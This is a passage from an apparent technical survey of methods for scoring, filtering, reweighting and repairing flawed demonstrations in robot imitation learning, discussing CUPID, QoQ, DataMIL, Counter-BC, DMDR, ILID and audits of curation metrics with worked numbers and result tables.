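CUPID's derivation does not fully explain its success here. If every rollout fails, a slight change in the policy leaves the success rate at or near zero, so the true influence of every demonstration is also close to zero. CUPID still produced a useful ranking, probably because its approximation works as a similarity measure. The sliding demonstrations got low scores because their gradients resembled those of the failed rollouts. Removing such demonstrations helps only if the dataset also contains a strategy that succeeds.

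### A misleading background

In Bookshelf, the robot had to take a particular book from a shelf. If nothing lay on top of it, the robot could pull it out horizontally. If another book was stacked on top, it had to use a vertical pulling motion so that the other book would not fall. The 120 demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but the background differed:

| Situation | Correct motion | White background | Dark background |
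|---|---|---:|---:|
| Book alone | Horizontal | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top | Vertical | 20 | 40 |

Of the demonstrations with a white background, 75% used the horizontal motion. A policy could therefore lower its loss by attending to the background instead of the stacked book. The policy trained on all the data succeeded in only 44% of tests with a white background. It often failed because it pulled horizontally and the upper book fell.

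The harm here comes from the proportions of the demonstrations, since every operator chose the right motion and no demonstration is bad in itself. CUPID removed many of the horizontal demonstrations with a white background, and success rose to 84%. DemInf favored the horizontal motion because it varies less, and its selection hardly improved the policy.

Demo-SCORE's classifier apparently associated failure with the stacked book, which was present whenever the upper book fell. Removing demonstrations that show a stacked book makes the imbalance worse, because those are the only examples of the vertical motion. CUPID avoided this mistake by tracing the wrong motion to the demonstrations the policy learned it from. The improvement, from 11 to 21 successes in 25 rollouts per policy, is large enough to be convincing for this one task.

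### Scoring against good demonstrations

Rollouts take time and can damage a real robot. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a small validation set, usually 10 to 20 demonstrations known to be good. Their method, QoQ, gives a high score to training examples that would lower the policy's loss on this set.

Let g(s, a) be the gradient of log π(a|s), rescaled to length 1. The score of a recorded step is

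score(s, a) = max over validation steps (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a)

If the gradients for a recorded step and a validation action point the same way, training on that step also makes the validation action more likely. QoQ leaves out the Hessian to save computation. It averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

CUPID adds up a demonstration's effects on all the rollout steps, while QoQ uses only the best match for each recorded step. Lee and colleagues argue that most validation steps are irrelevant to any given action. For example, how the robot reaches for an object is little evidence of how well an operator turned a screw. In their test on grasping a banana, using only the best match led to higher success than averaging.

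Scoring whole demonstrations also worked better than choosing single steps. The highest-scoring steps were disproportionately grasps, so a dataset built from them contained too few examples of reaching. DemInf's step scores had the opposite fault because they were lowest around the grasp.

Half the demonstrations in robomimic's soda can data are throws, and QoQ kept almost only the correct placements. A policy trained on its selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. In the real-world banana task, 40 of the 100 demonstrations were failed grasps. Training on QoQ's selection gave a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method.

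These datasets are easier to filter than most. A success check would have removed every throw and every failed grasp, and Lee and colleagues set the number of demonstrations QoQ kept to match the number of successes. The filtering also relied on someone knowing which part of the soda can task was informative. They cut the approach to the can out of the validation demonstrations because it looks the same whether the operator places the can or throws it.

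A more revealing test used a dataset without failed demonstrations. It contained 20 demonstrations each of a robot picking up and placing a peach, a mango, a snack and a pack of gum, and the goal was to learn to do the same with a banana. QoQ selected the most useful half, using 10 banana demonstrations as the validation set. The policy trained on that half succeeded 93.3% of the time, much more often than one trained on all 80. This shows that QoQ can find relevant demonstrations, but not that it can recognize a clumsy operator who always succeeds.

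QoQ can also use rollouts when no validation set exists, which makes it close to CUPID. On a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures, weighting the two by the number of rollouts. A new policy trained using these scores opened the cabinet more often than the original.

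### Predicting the result of training on a subset

DataMIL, by Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, addresses a related problem. Engineers have a few demonstrations of a new task and a large collection from other tasks, robots or laboratories, and they want to know which parts of the collection to add. The method builds a datamodel, a formula that predicts how well a policy would do if it trained on any given subset D′ of the collection:

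predicted performance(D′) = Σ score(z), for all z in D′

One way to find the scores is to train policies on many random subsets and fit the formula to the results. Suppose policies trained on A and B, on A and C, and on B and C succeed 60%, 50% and 30% of the time. The scores that fit are 40 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, so engineers would choose A first and C last.

This requires too many training runs for large policies. The second way gives every example an adjustable weight and differentiates through training to find how each weight affects the final result. It is an influence function too, but it follows the actual training steps instead of relying on an approximate Hessian.

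Dass and colleagues measure performance in the datamodel by the loss on held-out demonstrations of the new task, rather than by success in rollouts. Computing this loss needs no robot, and they can differentiate it. They checked this choice on a simulated task in which the robot moves an object past a wall. Selecting data by loss led to only slightly lower success than selecting it by rollouts. The policies trained on the selected data succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on the whole collection.

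Held-out loss can mislead here, as it did in Cowling's ball task. If the target demonstrations begin with an idle period, examples that teach the robot to stay still will lower the loss. Loss seems to work better for choosing data than for comparing finished policies, perhaps because examples from the wrong task or with plainly wrong actions raise it a lot. Small differences between competent operators are a harder case, and QoQ and DataMIL have been tested on them less than CUPID has.

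Across 50 simulated tasks, DataMIL raised success by about 10% over the best earlier methods. The dataset mixed expert demonstrations with poor attempts by a learning program, so a method had to both select data from the right task and reject bad actions. Methods that selected data with similar states failed to reject the bad actions, and those that selected data with similar actions chose the wrong tasks.

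The highest- and lowest-scoring examples often looked alike, showing the same robot or coming from the same source. Dass and colleagues explain that similar states can be paired with very different actions, some of which help on the new task while others harm it. A conflicting action does the most damage in a state that the policy will visit, so the most harmful data can closely resemble the most useful data.

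The four methods differ in their targets and in what they cost before the final policy is trained:

| Method | Target | Rollouts | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Success of rollouts | At several checkpoints | One preliminary policy and small classifiers |
| CUPID | Success of rollouts | At one checkpoint | One preliminary policy, plus scoring that costs about as much as training it |
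| QoQ | Loss on good demonstrations | None required | One preliminary policy and a gradient for every recorded step |
| DataMIL | Loss on good demonstrations | None | Several times the cost of training on all the data |

### The price of a score

In Demo-SCORE's real-robot tests, the engineers ran 100 or 125 rollouts per task. They had 224 demonstrations of the jellybean task and 40 to 120 of each of the other four. On three of those four, they ran at least twice as many rollouts as they had demonstrations. They could have spent that rollout time recording many more demonstrations with the strategy that worked, if they had known which one it was. The rollouts take less extra time when engineers would have run them anyway to evaluate the policy.

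Fewer rollouts make the scores noisier. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 10 percentage points with 25 rollouts and 5 with 100. Filtering needs less precision, because it only has to rank harmful demonstrations below helpful ones. Agia and colleagues report that CUPID's selections stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 on Transport. But they judged this by the average human quality label of the selected demonstrations, and their own results show that these labels don't reliably predict the policy's success.

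Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues cut the graphics-processor time needed to compute influence scores for π0 from about 8,055 hours to 26. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) describes PICKER, which requires no training before scoring. It does require an already trained general-purpose policy, whose errors on each candidate demonstration it compares with the policy's errors on target demonstrations. Engineers can also score the data with a small policy and train a large one on the selected demonstrations. Agia and colleagues trained π0 this way on the rope and box tasks, and its success rate rose on both.

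A more basic weakness is that all the influence methods add up the effects of single demonstrations. Suppose five recordings of a state have the action +1 and five have −1, so a policy trained with squared error outputs 0. The influence formula predicts that removing any one of the −1 recordings raises the output by 0.1. That adds up to 0.5 for all five, but removing all five raises the output to 1.0. Each removal increases the effect of the next, but the formula calculates every effect from the original dataset.

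Errors in the other direction can be more harmful. If two demonstrations show the same way of recovering a fallen nut, removing either does little damage because the other remains. Both can therefore score near zero, and a filter may remove both. *TUCO* (2026) tries to prevent this by estimating each demonstration's effect on every rollout separately. Demonstrations that support the same rollouts then have similar estimates, so the method can favor a set of demonstrations that support different rollouts.

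None of these scores determines how many demonstrations to remove. Demo-SCORE has a built-in cutoff, but it depends on how often the preliminary policy succeeded. With QoQ, engineers keep half the data if they don't know how many demonstrations succeeded. CUPID only ranks the demonstrations, and in Agia and colleagues' tests the right amount to remove ranged from about 85% of the data on Lift to almost none on Square.

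## Weighting, correcting or labeling bad data instead of removing it

Removing a flawed demonstration also discards its good steps and recoveries, which a small dataset may not contain elsewhere. Engineers can instead give the demonstration less weight in training, correct its recorded actions, or label it so the policy learns good and bad behavior separately.

### Weighting the loss

Weighted BC multiplies each recorded pair's share of the loss by a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1:

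L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Ordinary BC gives every pair a weight of 1, and filtering changes the weight of removed pairs to 0. With other weights, a flexible policy matches each action's share of the total weight in a state instead of its share of the recordings. If 80 correct actions have a weight of 1 and 20 mistakes have a weight of 0.25, the policy makes the mistake 5/85, or 5.9%, of the time instead of 20%. Only the relative weights within a state matter here, so cutting every weight in a state from 1 to 0.1 leaves the best policy for that state unchanged.

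Weighting works especially well for tremor. In an earlier example, half the recordings had a standard deviation of 0.1 and half had 0.3, and removing the shaky half reduced the policy's error by a factor of 2.5. Keeping all the recordings with weights proportional to 1/variance reduces it by a factor of 2.8. If the shaky half has a standard deviation of only 0.15, removing it raises the error by 23%, while weighting lowers it by 15%. With a systematic error, however, any weight above zero can leave some of the error in the policy, no matter how much data there is.

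The weights can come from any scoring method, including influence scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, or from the policy itself.

### Using an earlier policy as the weight

In *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) train a policy with ordinary BC, then train again, weighting each recorded action by the probability the first policy assigns to it. Each new policy supplies the weights for the next round.

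Suppose operators act correctly 80 times in some state and make the same mistake 20 times. Ordinary BC learns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two actions. Weighting each demonstration by its action's probability gives the correct action a total weight of 80 × 0.8 = 64 and the mistake 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the next policy acts correctly 64/68, or 94.1%, of the time. Reweighting the original demonstrations with the new policy's probabilities gives totals of 75.3 and 1.2, which raises the figure to 98.5%. If the mistake is the more common action, the same procedure makes the policy worse.

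| Policy | Correct action in 80% of recordings | Correct action in 40% of recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary BC | 80% | 40% |
| After one round of weighting | 94.1% | 30.8% |
| After two rounds | 98.5% | 22.9% |
| After four rounds | 99.9% | 11.6% |

In the twenty-decision task, two rounds of weighting raise the success rate from 1.2% to 73%. Lowering the temperature would have the same effect without retraining, because one round of weighting is equivalent to setting τ to 1/2 and two rounds to setting it to 1/3.

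The method helps more when the policy outputs a single Gaussian. If 80% of the recorded actions are +1 and 20% are −1, the Gaussian's mean is 0.6, and lowering the temperature doesn't change it. The method gives +1 more weight than −1 because +1 is closer to the mean and so has a higher density. The mean moves to 0.93 after one round and to almost exactly 1 after two. With an even split, both actions have the same weight and the mean stays at 0.

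Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. The demonstrator was a trained policy that took bad actions at up to half of the steps. In each of five rounds, the full method trains five policies on separate parts of the data and averages their probabilities, which takes 25 times as much computation as BC. In one comparison with 50,000 recorded steps, plain BC averaged 0.20 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Averaging five BC policies raised the score to 0.44, and also applying the method's weights raised it to 0.75. The full method matched the expert on two of the robots but scored 0.57 and 0.36 on the others.

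Results were worse when the bad action was always zero, because identical actions, such as idle commands, can have the highest density even when they are in the minority.

Another test found little benefit from the weights. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, compared the method with a plain average of five BC policies on four tasks. When a robot arm had to pick up an object, the method succeeded 53% of the time and the plain average 51%. They added noise to the recorded states as well as the actions, which makes conflicting actions harder to recognize.

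### The assumption that good data are the majority

Many such methods assume that more than half of the recorded steps come from an expert. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) make this explicit in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*. They treat the dataset as a mixture, with a share α of the steps from an expert and the rest from someone worse, and require α to be greater than 0.5. They call this a typical assumption for learning from noisy data.

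Without outside information, a method needs some assumption like this. If 60% of operators release the nut above the peg and 40% release it too early, the recorded actions alone don't show which group is right, because the same split could occur in a task where the early release is correct.

Sasaki and Yamashina's method needs the correct action to be the most common one in each state, so a majority of correct actions across the whole dataset is not enough. If 60% of the operators made the same error at one of the 269 steps in an average Square demonstration, and no one made any other errors, 99.8% of the recorded steps would be correct, but the method would still strengthen the error. The method can also succeed without a majority of correct actions if the mistakes are scattered.

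*USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) also assumes that correct actions are the majority, and is for discrete actions, such as turning left or right. Like some filters, it treats steps with a high loss as likely mistakes. It keeps these steps in the training data but adds "negative learning", a loss term that teaches a network which answers are wrong. Giving mistakes a negative weight in the BC loss would not work, because the loss could fall without limit as the probability of the mistaken actions approached zero.

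### Weighting by the operator's skill

Knowing who recorded each demonstration can help a method favor good demonstrations even when most are bad. ILEED, introduced by Mark Beliaev, Andy Shih and colleagues in 2022, estimates the operators' skill while learning the policy. According to Sagheb and Losey, it weights each action by the operator's estimated skill in that state and treats consistent behavior as a sign of skill.

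A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose one operator chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time, and two others do so 60% of the time. In some state, the skilled operator goes left and the others go right. If left is correct, the chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If right is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. Assuming both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the probability that left is correct is 89%.

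The calculation also assumes that the operators make mistakes independently. If the two weaker operators share a bad habit, they will agree with each other, and the skilled operator will look like the inconsistent one.

Sagheb and Losey tested a version of this idea that doesn't use the operators' identities and gives each state a single weight. It did worse than plain BC on two of four simulated tasks and better on the other two. In their air hockey experiment, the robot stayed near its starting position and often missed the puck. These results are weak evidence about ILEED, because a weight shared by all the actions in a state can't favor the skilled operator's action over the others.

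### Weighting with a few trusted demonstrations

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, assume that engineers have a few trusted demonstrations and many others of unknown quality. Earlier methods gave high weights to steps that resembled the trusted ones. This leaves the policy with little guidance in states that the trusted demonstrations never reach. Yue and colleagues' method, ILID, judges actions by where they lead:

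1. Train a classifier to distinguish states in the trusted demonstrations from states in the combined data.
2. Use the classifier to find states in the other recordings that resemble trusted ones.
3. Select up to K steps that come just before each of these states.
4. Train the policy on steps that resemble trusted ones in both state and action, plus any selected steps that start outside the trusted states.

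ILID can separate a mistake from the recovery that follows. If an operator closes the gripper too early in a familiar state, ILID ignores that action because the trusted demonstrations show what to do there. If the mistake pushes the nut into an unfamiliar position, ILID keeps the steps that bring the attempt back to a familiar state.

Yue and colleagues tested ILID on three robomimic tasks with camera images, using 25 trusted demonstrations and 1,000 low-quality recordings. The table gives scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

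| Task | BC, trusted data | BC, all data | Best weighting by similarity | ILID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift | 49 | 29 | 57 | 90 |
| Can | 14 | 21 | 22 | 39 |
| Square | 2 | 5 | 13 | 38 |

On Lift, the low-quality recordings made ordinary BC much worse, but ILID learned a good policy from the same data. ILID had the highest score on 20 of 21 tasks. Each score comes from only three training runs with ten rollouts each, but many of the gaps are large. When Yue and colleagues let the selected steps compete with trusted actions in trusted states, training became unstable and ineffective.

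ILID depends on overlap between the trusted demonstrations and the other recordings. If only an expert can reach the states in the trusted demonstrations, no step in the other recordings leads to them, so ILID has no recoveries to select.

### Letting the policy choose nearby actions

Weighting can only favor some recorded actions over others. If every operator's hand shakes, all of the recorded actions may be slightly wrong. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, lets the policy choose an action close to the recorded one.

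For each recorded action a, Counter-BC samples a set of alternatives within a distance Δ of a. Let Z be the total probability that the policy gives to this set, and let π̂ be its probabilities within the set, rescaled to add up to 1. Their loss for one recorded pair simplifies to

H(π̂) − log Z

The term −log Z is large if the policy is likely to act outside the set. The entropy H(π̂) is large if the policy spreads its probability over many actions inside the set. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy concentrates its probability on one action, which can be any action in the set. When Δ is zero, the set contains only the recorded action and the loss is the same as in ordinary BC.

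Suppose two recordings pass through almost the same state with the actions 0.3 and 0.7. A flexible network trained with ordinary BC can use the tiny difference between the states to output 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. If Δ is 0.25, any action from 0.45 to 0.55 lies within both sets, so a policy that outputs 0.5 in both states has the lowest possible loss. Networks tend to change their output gradually from one state to the next, which favors this simpler solution.

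Sagheb and Losey compared Counter-BC with plain BC, Sasaki and Yamashina's method, and BC with memory in simulation, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the actions. Without noise, all the methods performed about equally well. As the noise grew, Counter-BC's performance fell more slowly than that of the others. In a car-racing task with camera images, all the methods were close to chance at the highest noise levels. Sasaki and Yamashina's method sometimes performed best when the demonstrator acted correctly at most steps and randomly at the rest, because the most common action was then the right one.

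Human data gave similar results. On robomimic's can task, with demonstrations from six operators, Counter-BC's relative improvement in success rate was 21% over plain BC, 15% over BC with memory and 11% over Sasaki and Yamashina's method. In the air hockey experiment, 20 people each recorded two minutes of play, and Counter-BC hit the puck more often than the other methods. All the policies in these tests output a single Gaussian. Sagheb and Losey suggest combining Counter-BC with diffusion policies but did not test this.

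A larger Δ lets the policy lose more detail. Sagheb and Losey recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5 for actions rescaled to a unit sphere. In their tests with human data, performance first rose with Δ, then fell, sometimes below that of plain BC. If the correct action follows a V shape as the state changes, a policy trained with a large enough Δ can output a straight line at no extra loss, which removes the turn.

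Counter-BC can also fail when demonstrators use different strategies. Sagheb and Losey expect it to settle on one of two routes around an obstacle, which is harmless if both routes work, but the loss also permits an action between the two. If one route requires an action of −0.3, the other requires +0.3 and Δ is 0.4, then 0 lies within both sets, and the robot can drive straight into the obstacle at no extra loss.

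Counter-BC doesn't help when every operator makes the same mistake. If they all open the gripper too early, the recordings already have a simple explanation, and a policy that copies the mistake has a low loss.

### Repairing outliers

Chen, Yong and Sun's method, DMDR, first looks for clean data and then uses it to repair the rest:

1. Compress the recorded states and actions with two separate networks.
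2. Measure how isolated each compressed state or action is from its neighbors. Treat the less isolated half of the states, and the less isolated half of the actions, as clean.
3. Train two diffusion models on the pairs in which both parts look clean. One predicts a state from its action, and the other predicts an action from its state.
4. If only one part of a pair looks faulty, estimate how much noise it contains. Leave it alone if the estimate is low, and otherwise use the matching diffusion model to remove the noise.
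5. Discard pairs in which both parts look faulty, and train the policy on the rest.

Starting from the faulty value preserves whatever information it still contains. On a simulated walking task, this gave an average return of 5,066, compared with 3,453 when the diffusion models generated replacements from scratch.

Chen, Yong and Sun tested DMDR on demonstrations from trained agents, not from people. They added noise to 20% of the states and, independently, to 20% of the actions. The table gives the success rates of BC policies on the picking task.

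| Added noise | BC on noisy data | BC after DMDR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian, zero mean | 44% | 91% |
| Uniform, zero mean | 75% | 72% |
| Gaussian, shifted by 0.4 | 9% | 76% |
| Uniform, shifted by 0.4 | 0% | 36% |

DMDR did not help with zero-mean uniform noise. Chen, Yong and Sun explain that this noise fills the space evenly, so faulty values don't look isolated. The repaired data helped a diffusion policy even more than it helped BC, raising the diffusion policy's success rate from 26% to 97% under Gaussian noise.

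When the share of corrupted states and actions rose from 20% to 40%, both BC and DMDR generally got worse, but DMDR kept a clear lead on picking, pushing and walking. On a task where a robot hand rotates a block, DMDR had little advantage at 20% but did better than BC at 40%.

The rule that half the data is clean also makes DMDR discard too much data. With 20% noise, only about 4% of pairs should have two faulty parts, but DMDR discarded 26% of the data in the picking task. Trusting a larger share kept more data but let more noise into the diffusion models. Trusting only 40% of the values lowered the success rate to 33%.

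These tests don't show that DMDR can repair human mistakes, because the added noise changed isolated numbers in the recordings without moving the robot. A person's fumble lasts many steps, changes the real state and may look much like other people's fumbles, so it may not be an outlier. DMDR can repair shifted values when most of the data is unshifted, but if every action had the same shift, there would be no clean examples to learn from. Chen, Yong and Sun leave poor but uncorrupted demonstrations to future work.

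Repairing a rare but valid action can do more harm than deleting it. Suppose most demonstrations go around an obstacle and a few go over the top. If DMDR flags an action from the rare route, it keeps the state, with the gripper above the obstacle, but may replace the action with one that suits the common route. The training set then contains a wrong action that nobody demonstrated in that state.

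Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, instead choose corrections by their predicted outcome. For a state in a failed robot rollout, their method finds a similar state in a successful one and uses it to propose several alternative actions. A learned model predicts what each action would lead to, and a second model estimates how close that outcome is to success. The action with the best estimate becomes the new training target.

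On seven real tasks, the full system achieved an average success rate of 81%, compared with 40% for BC. It also learned from the robot's successful rollouts, so the corrections account for only part of the gain. This approach doesn't require the right action to be common, but it needs rollouts with known outcomes and models pretrained on videos of people. It has been used to correct robots' failures, but not faulty human demonstrations.

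### Training on everything with a quality label

Engineers can also leave the recordings unchanged and give the network a label c, such as "success" or "failure", as an extra input, so the policy becomes π(a | s, c). They train the policy on all the labeled data and always set c to "success" during rollouts.

In Robomimic's soda can data, for example, half of the 200 demonstrations throw the can instead of placing it. Labeling every throw "failure" would remove the conflict between the two actions. The approach and the grasp look the same under both labels, so the network can learn them from all 200 demonstrations.

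By Bayes' rule, a flexible policy trained this way learns

π(a | s, success) ∝ p(a | s) · p(success | s, a)

This gives the same result as weighted BC when each action's weight is the chance that it belongs to a successful attempt. Suppose 80% of operators act correctly in some state and 20% make a mistake. If 90% of the correct actions and 30% of the mistakes belong to successful attempts, the policy acts correctly 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or 92%, of the time.

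With unlimited data, keeping only the successes would give the same policy in these states. The failures help only because the network uses the same parameters for both labels. For example, training on failures can help it learn to interpret camera images or approach the can. In states that appear only in failures, the network was never trained with the "success" label, so its output for that label is an extrapolation.

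A label for the whole attempt also misses mistakes that the operator corrected. All 300 demonstrations in the six-operator Square dataset would be labeled "success", so the label would not distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones.

RECAP, introduced by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025, uses labels for short stretches of behavior. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who use the same kind of label, describe RECAP as combining demonstrations, the robot's own rollouts and expert interventions. In their version, a network V estimates how close a state is to success. The score for a chunk of H actions is

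score = rewards during the chunk + V(state after the chunk) − V(state before it)

A chunk gets the good label if its score exceeds a threshold set for the task, so a missed grasp could get the bad label even if the attempt later succeeds. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave every human demonstration the good label when they first trained each policy, so their results don't show whether labels can neutralize human mistakes.

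*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) compared training on successes alone with training on all attempts. The tasks were hard for people to demonstrate: carrying a plate of tomatoes, standing a marker upright and pouring wine. Guardrails, which are short programs that change risky commands, such as a command that would tilt the plate, were active while people recorded the data and, in some tests, during the policy's rollouts. The table gives success rates over ten rollouts.

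| Training data | Guardrails in rollouts | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successes only | Yes | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| All attempts | Yes | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Successes only | No | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| All attempts | No | 0% | 40% | 40% |

With guardrails, the policies trained on all attempts succeeded in 19 of 30 rollouts, and those trained only on successes succeeded in 15 of 30. Without guardrails, the totals were 8 and 7. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The full datasets were also larger, with 30, 30 and 60 attempts, compared with 19, 22 and 30 in the success-only datasets.

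Song and colleagues don't describe giving the policy a quality label, so the comparison tests only whether to keep imperfect attempts. Those attempts were probably less harmful as training data than ordinary failures, because the guardrails had changed some of the operators' riskier commands and the policy was trained on the changed versions.

### The information each method needs

Methods that require less information from people rely more heavily on assumptions about the errors.

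| Method | Extra information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and Yamashina | None | The correct action is the most probable one in each state |
| ILEED | Who recorded each demonstration | Skilled operators are consistent, and operators don't share mistakes |
| ILID | A few trusted demonstrations | Other recordings reach some of the same states |
| Counter-BC | A suitable distance Δ | The intended actions are close to the recorded ones and follow a simple pattern |
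| DMDR | None | At least half the data is clean, and errors are outliers |
| Quality labels | A label for each attempt or stretch of behavior | Good labels are more common for correct actions |

Sasaki and Yamashina, like Sagheb and Losey, object that labeling demonstrations takes too much human effort. The effort depends on the size of the dataset. The six-operator Square demonstrations last about 67 minutes in total, so one person could watch and label them in an afternoon. For a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, checking a few dozen trusted demonstrations for each task of interest is more realistic.

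## Does filtering improve the policy?

Researchers often don't distinguish between whether a scorer finds the bad demonstrations and whether a policy trained without them succeeds more often. They usually measure the first with AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random good demonstration above a random bad one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the scorer tends to rank bad demonstrations above good ones.

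Testing whether filtering improves the policy requires training new policies and running them, which takes much more work than checking which demonstrations the filter kept. For policies that use camera images, for example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports the average human label of the demonstrations each filter kept. It gives no success rates for policies retrained on those demonstrations, because retraining would have taken too much computation.

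### An audit with known faults

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested both claims on the same data. Bedi recorded a script solving a simulated pick-and-place task, then added faults to 40% of the recordings. In one dataset the faults were subtle: shaky commands, a fast tremor, a detour, or a recording that stopped halfway. In the other, the gripper opened while carrying the object and dropped it short of the goal.

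Seven scorers ranked the demonstrations without access to the fault labels. Bedi then trained BC policies on 150 demonstrations from the top-ranked part of each list. The unfiltered and perfectly filtered datasets also had 150 demonstrations each. The table gives AUROC and success rates, averaged over three training runs with 50 rollouts each.

| Scorer | Subtle faults: AUROC | Subtle faults: success | Early release: AUROC | Early release: success |
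|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Combined action score | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Spread of actions | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| No filtering | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
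| Perfect filtering | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

An isolation forest measures how easily a demonstration separates from the rest. It first reduces each demonstration to a few summary numbers, which here describe only the actions. A tree picks one of these numbers at random, splits the demonstrations at a random value, and repeats this within each group until every demonstration is alone. The forest averages the number of splits each demonstration needs across many trees, and demonstrations that need few splits count as outliers.

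Suppose 99 demonstrations have an average action size between 0.9 and 1.1, and one has 2.0. The first cut falls at random between 0.9 and 2.0, so it isolates the outlier 82% of the time. An ordinary demonstration needs about eight cuts. Tremor is easy to detect because it changes these summary numbers. An early release changes the timing of the gripper's opening but not the arm's commands, so averages over the whole recording barely change.

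The nearest-neighbor scorer summarizes the states as well as the actions, and gives a demonstration a low score if it is far from the few most similar ones. After an early release, the object stays behind while the arm moves on, so the recorded object positions look unusual. The scorer can detect this when the drops happen in different places, but if every operator dropped the object at the same spot, the faulty demonstrations would be close neighbors and could score well.

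The action-only scorers in the audit missed this fault because their summaries discard timing. The gripper command is an action, so a scorer that recorded when the gripper first opened could find the fault from the actions alone. This contradicts Bedi's conclusion that only scorers that use states can detect such errors. Bedi acknowledges choosing the two kinds of fault so that one would show up in the action statistics and the other only in the states.

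The success rates are much less certain than the AUROCs. With subtle faults, the isolation forest's success rate had a standard deviation of 11 points across three runs. Two other results with subtle faults are hard to explain as effects of filtering. The smoothness scorer ranked demonstrations no better than chance, yet filtering with it led to 70.0% success. The combined score ranked almost every faulty demonstration above the clean ones, but filtering with it did only as well as not filtering.

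The nearest-neighbor result for early release is stronger. It is about three standard errors above the result without filtering, although it is also the best of seven attempts. Nearest-neighbor filtering gained 12 of the 27 points that perfect filtering would have gained. Trajectory alignment, which compares each demonstration with the dataset's overall behavior, gained only one.

The nearest-neighbor scorer detects faulty demonstrations noticeably better than trajectory alignment, with an AUROC of 0.86 versus 0.76, although Bedi treats the two as similarly good. If the scores follow bell curves and each filter keeps 60% of the data, about 18% of the demonstrations kept by the nearest-neighbor filter would be faulty, compared with 25% for trajectory alignment. Part of the difference in success may therefore come from better detection.

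### Length as a shortcut

A scorer can reach a high AUROC by measuring how long a recording lasts. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) found an extreme case in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. In 64 of the dataset's 80 scripted demonstrations, the gripper opened partway through the lift and dropped the bowl.

The successful recordings ended after about 325 steps, while the failed ones ran to the 500-step limit. Five scorers reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000, including one that only measured path length. When Bedi cut every recording to its first 324 steps, that scorer's AUROC fell to 0.500 and the isolation forest's fell from 1.000 to 0.440. However, cutting also removed the fault from about 9% of the faulty recordings, because the gripper had not yet opened by step 324.

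The problem also affects demonstrations from people. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested several scorers on demonstrations from robomimic's better and worse operators. SAL, the smoothness measure based on the frequencies in the gripper's speed, separated the two groups almost perfectly on the can task, but so did length alone. Bassi then compared only demonstrations of similar length. The table gives the AUROCs.

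| Scorer | Can, all lengths | Can, similar lengths | Square, all lengths | Square, similar lengths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length alone | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.936 | 0.407 |
| SAL | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.898 | 0.480 |
| TED | 0.558 | 0.359 | 0.663 | 0.557 |
| Average jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.431 | 0.896 |

Jerk, the crude measure that SAL and TED were meant to improve on, did best among demonstrations of similar length. These groups are small, with 40 demonstrations on Can and 30 on Square, so the exact figures are uncertain. But on both tasks, SAL did worse and jerk did better as Bassi narrowed the range of lengths.

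Hejna and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their real-robot data. Their deliberately bad demonstrations were much longer than the good ones, and the researchers think the difference in length helped a competing scorer that estimates progress toward the goal.

Demonstration length is a sign of skill in robomimic, but a scorer that mostly measures length adds little to simply timing the demonstrations. It will also fail on a dataset where good and bad demonstrations take equally long.

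### Success rates that are hard to explain

The LIBERO audit also reports success rates, which appear almost unrelated to how well each filter detects bad demonstrations. Each filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations. The table gives the AUROC on the shortened recordings and the average success rate over three training runs.

| Scorer | AUROC | Success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gripper timing | 0.804 | 13.3% |
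| Gripper timing plus smoothness | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.712 | 58.9% |
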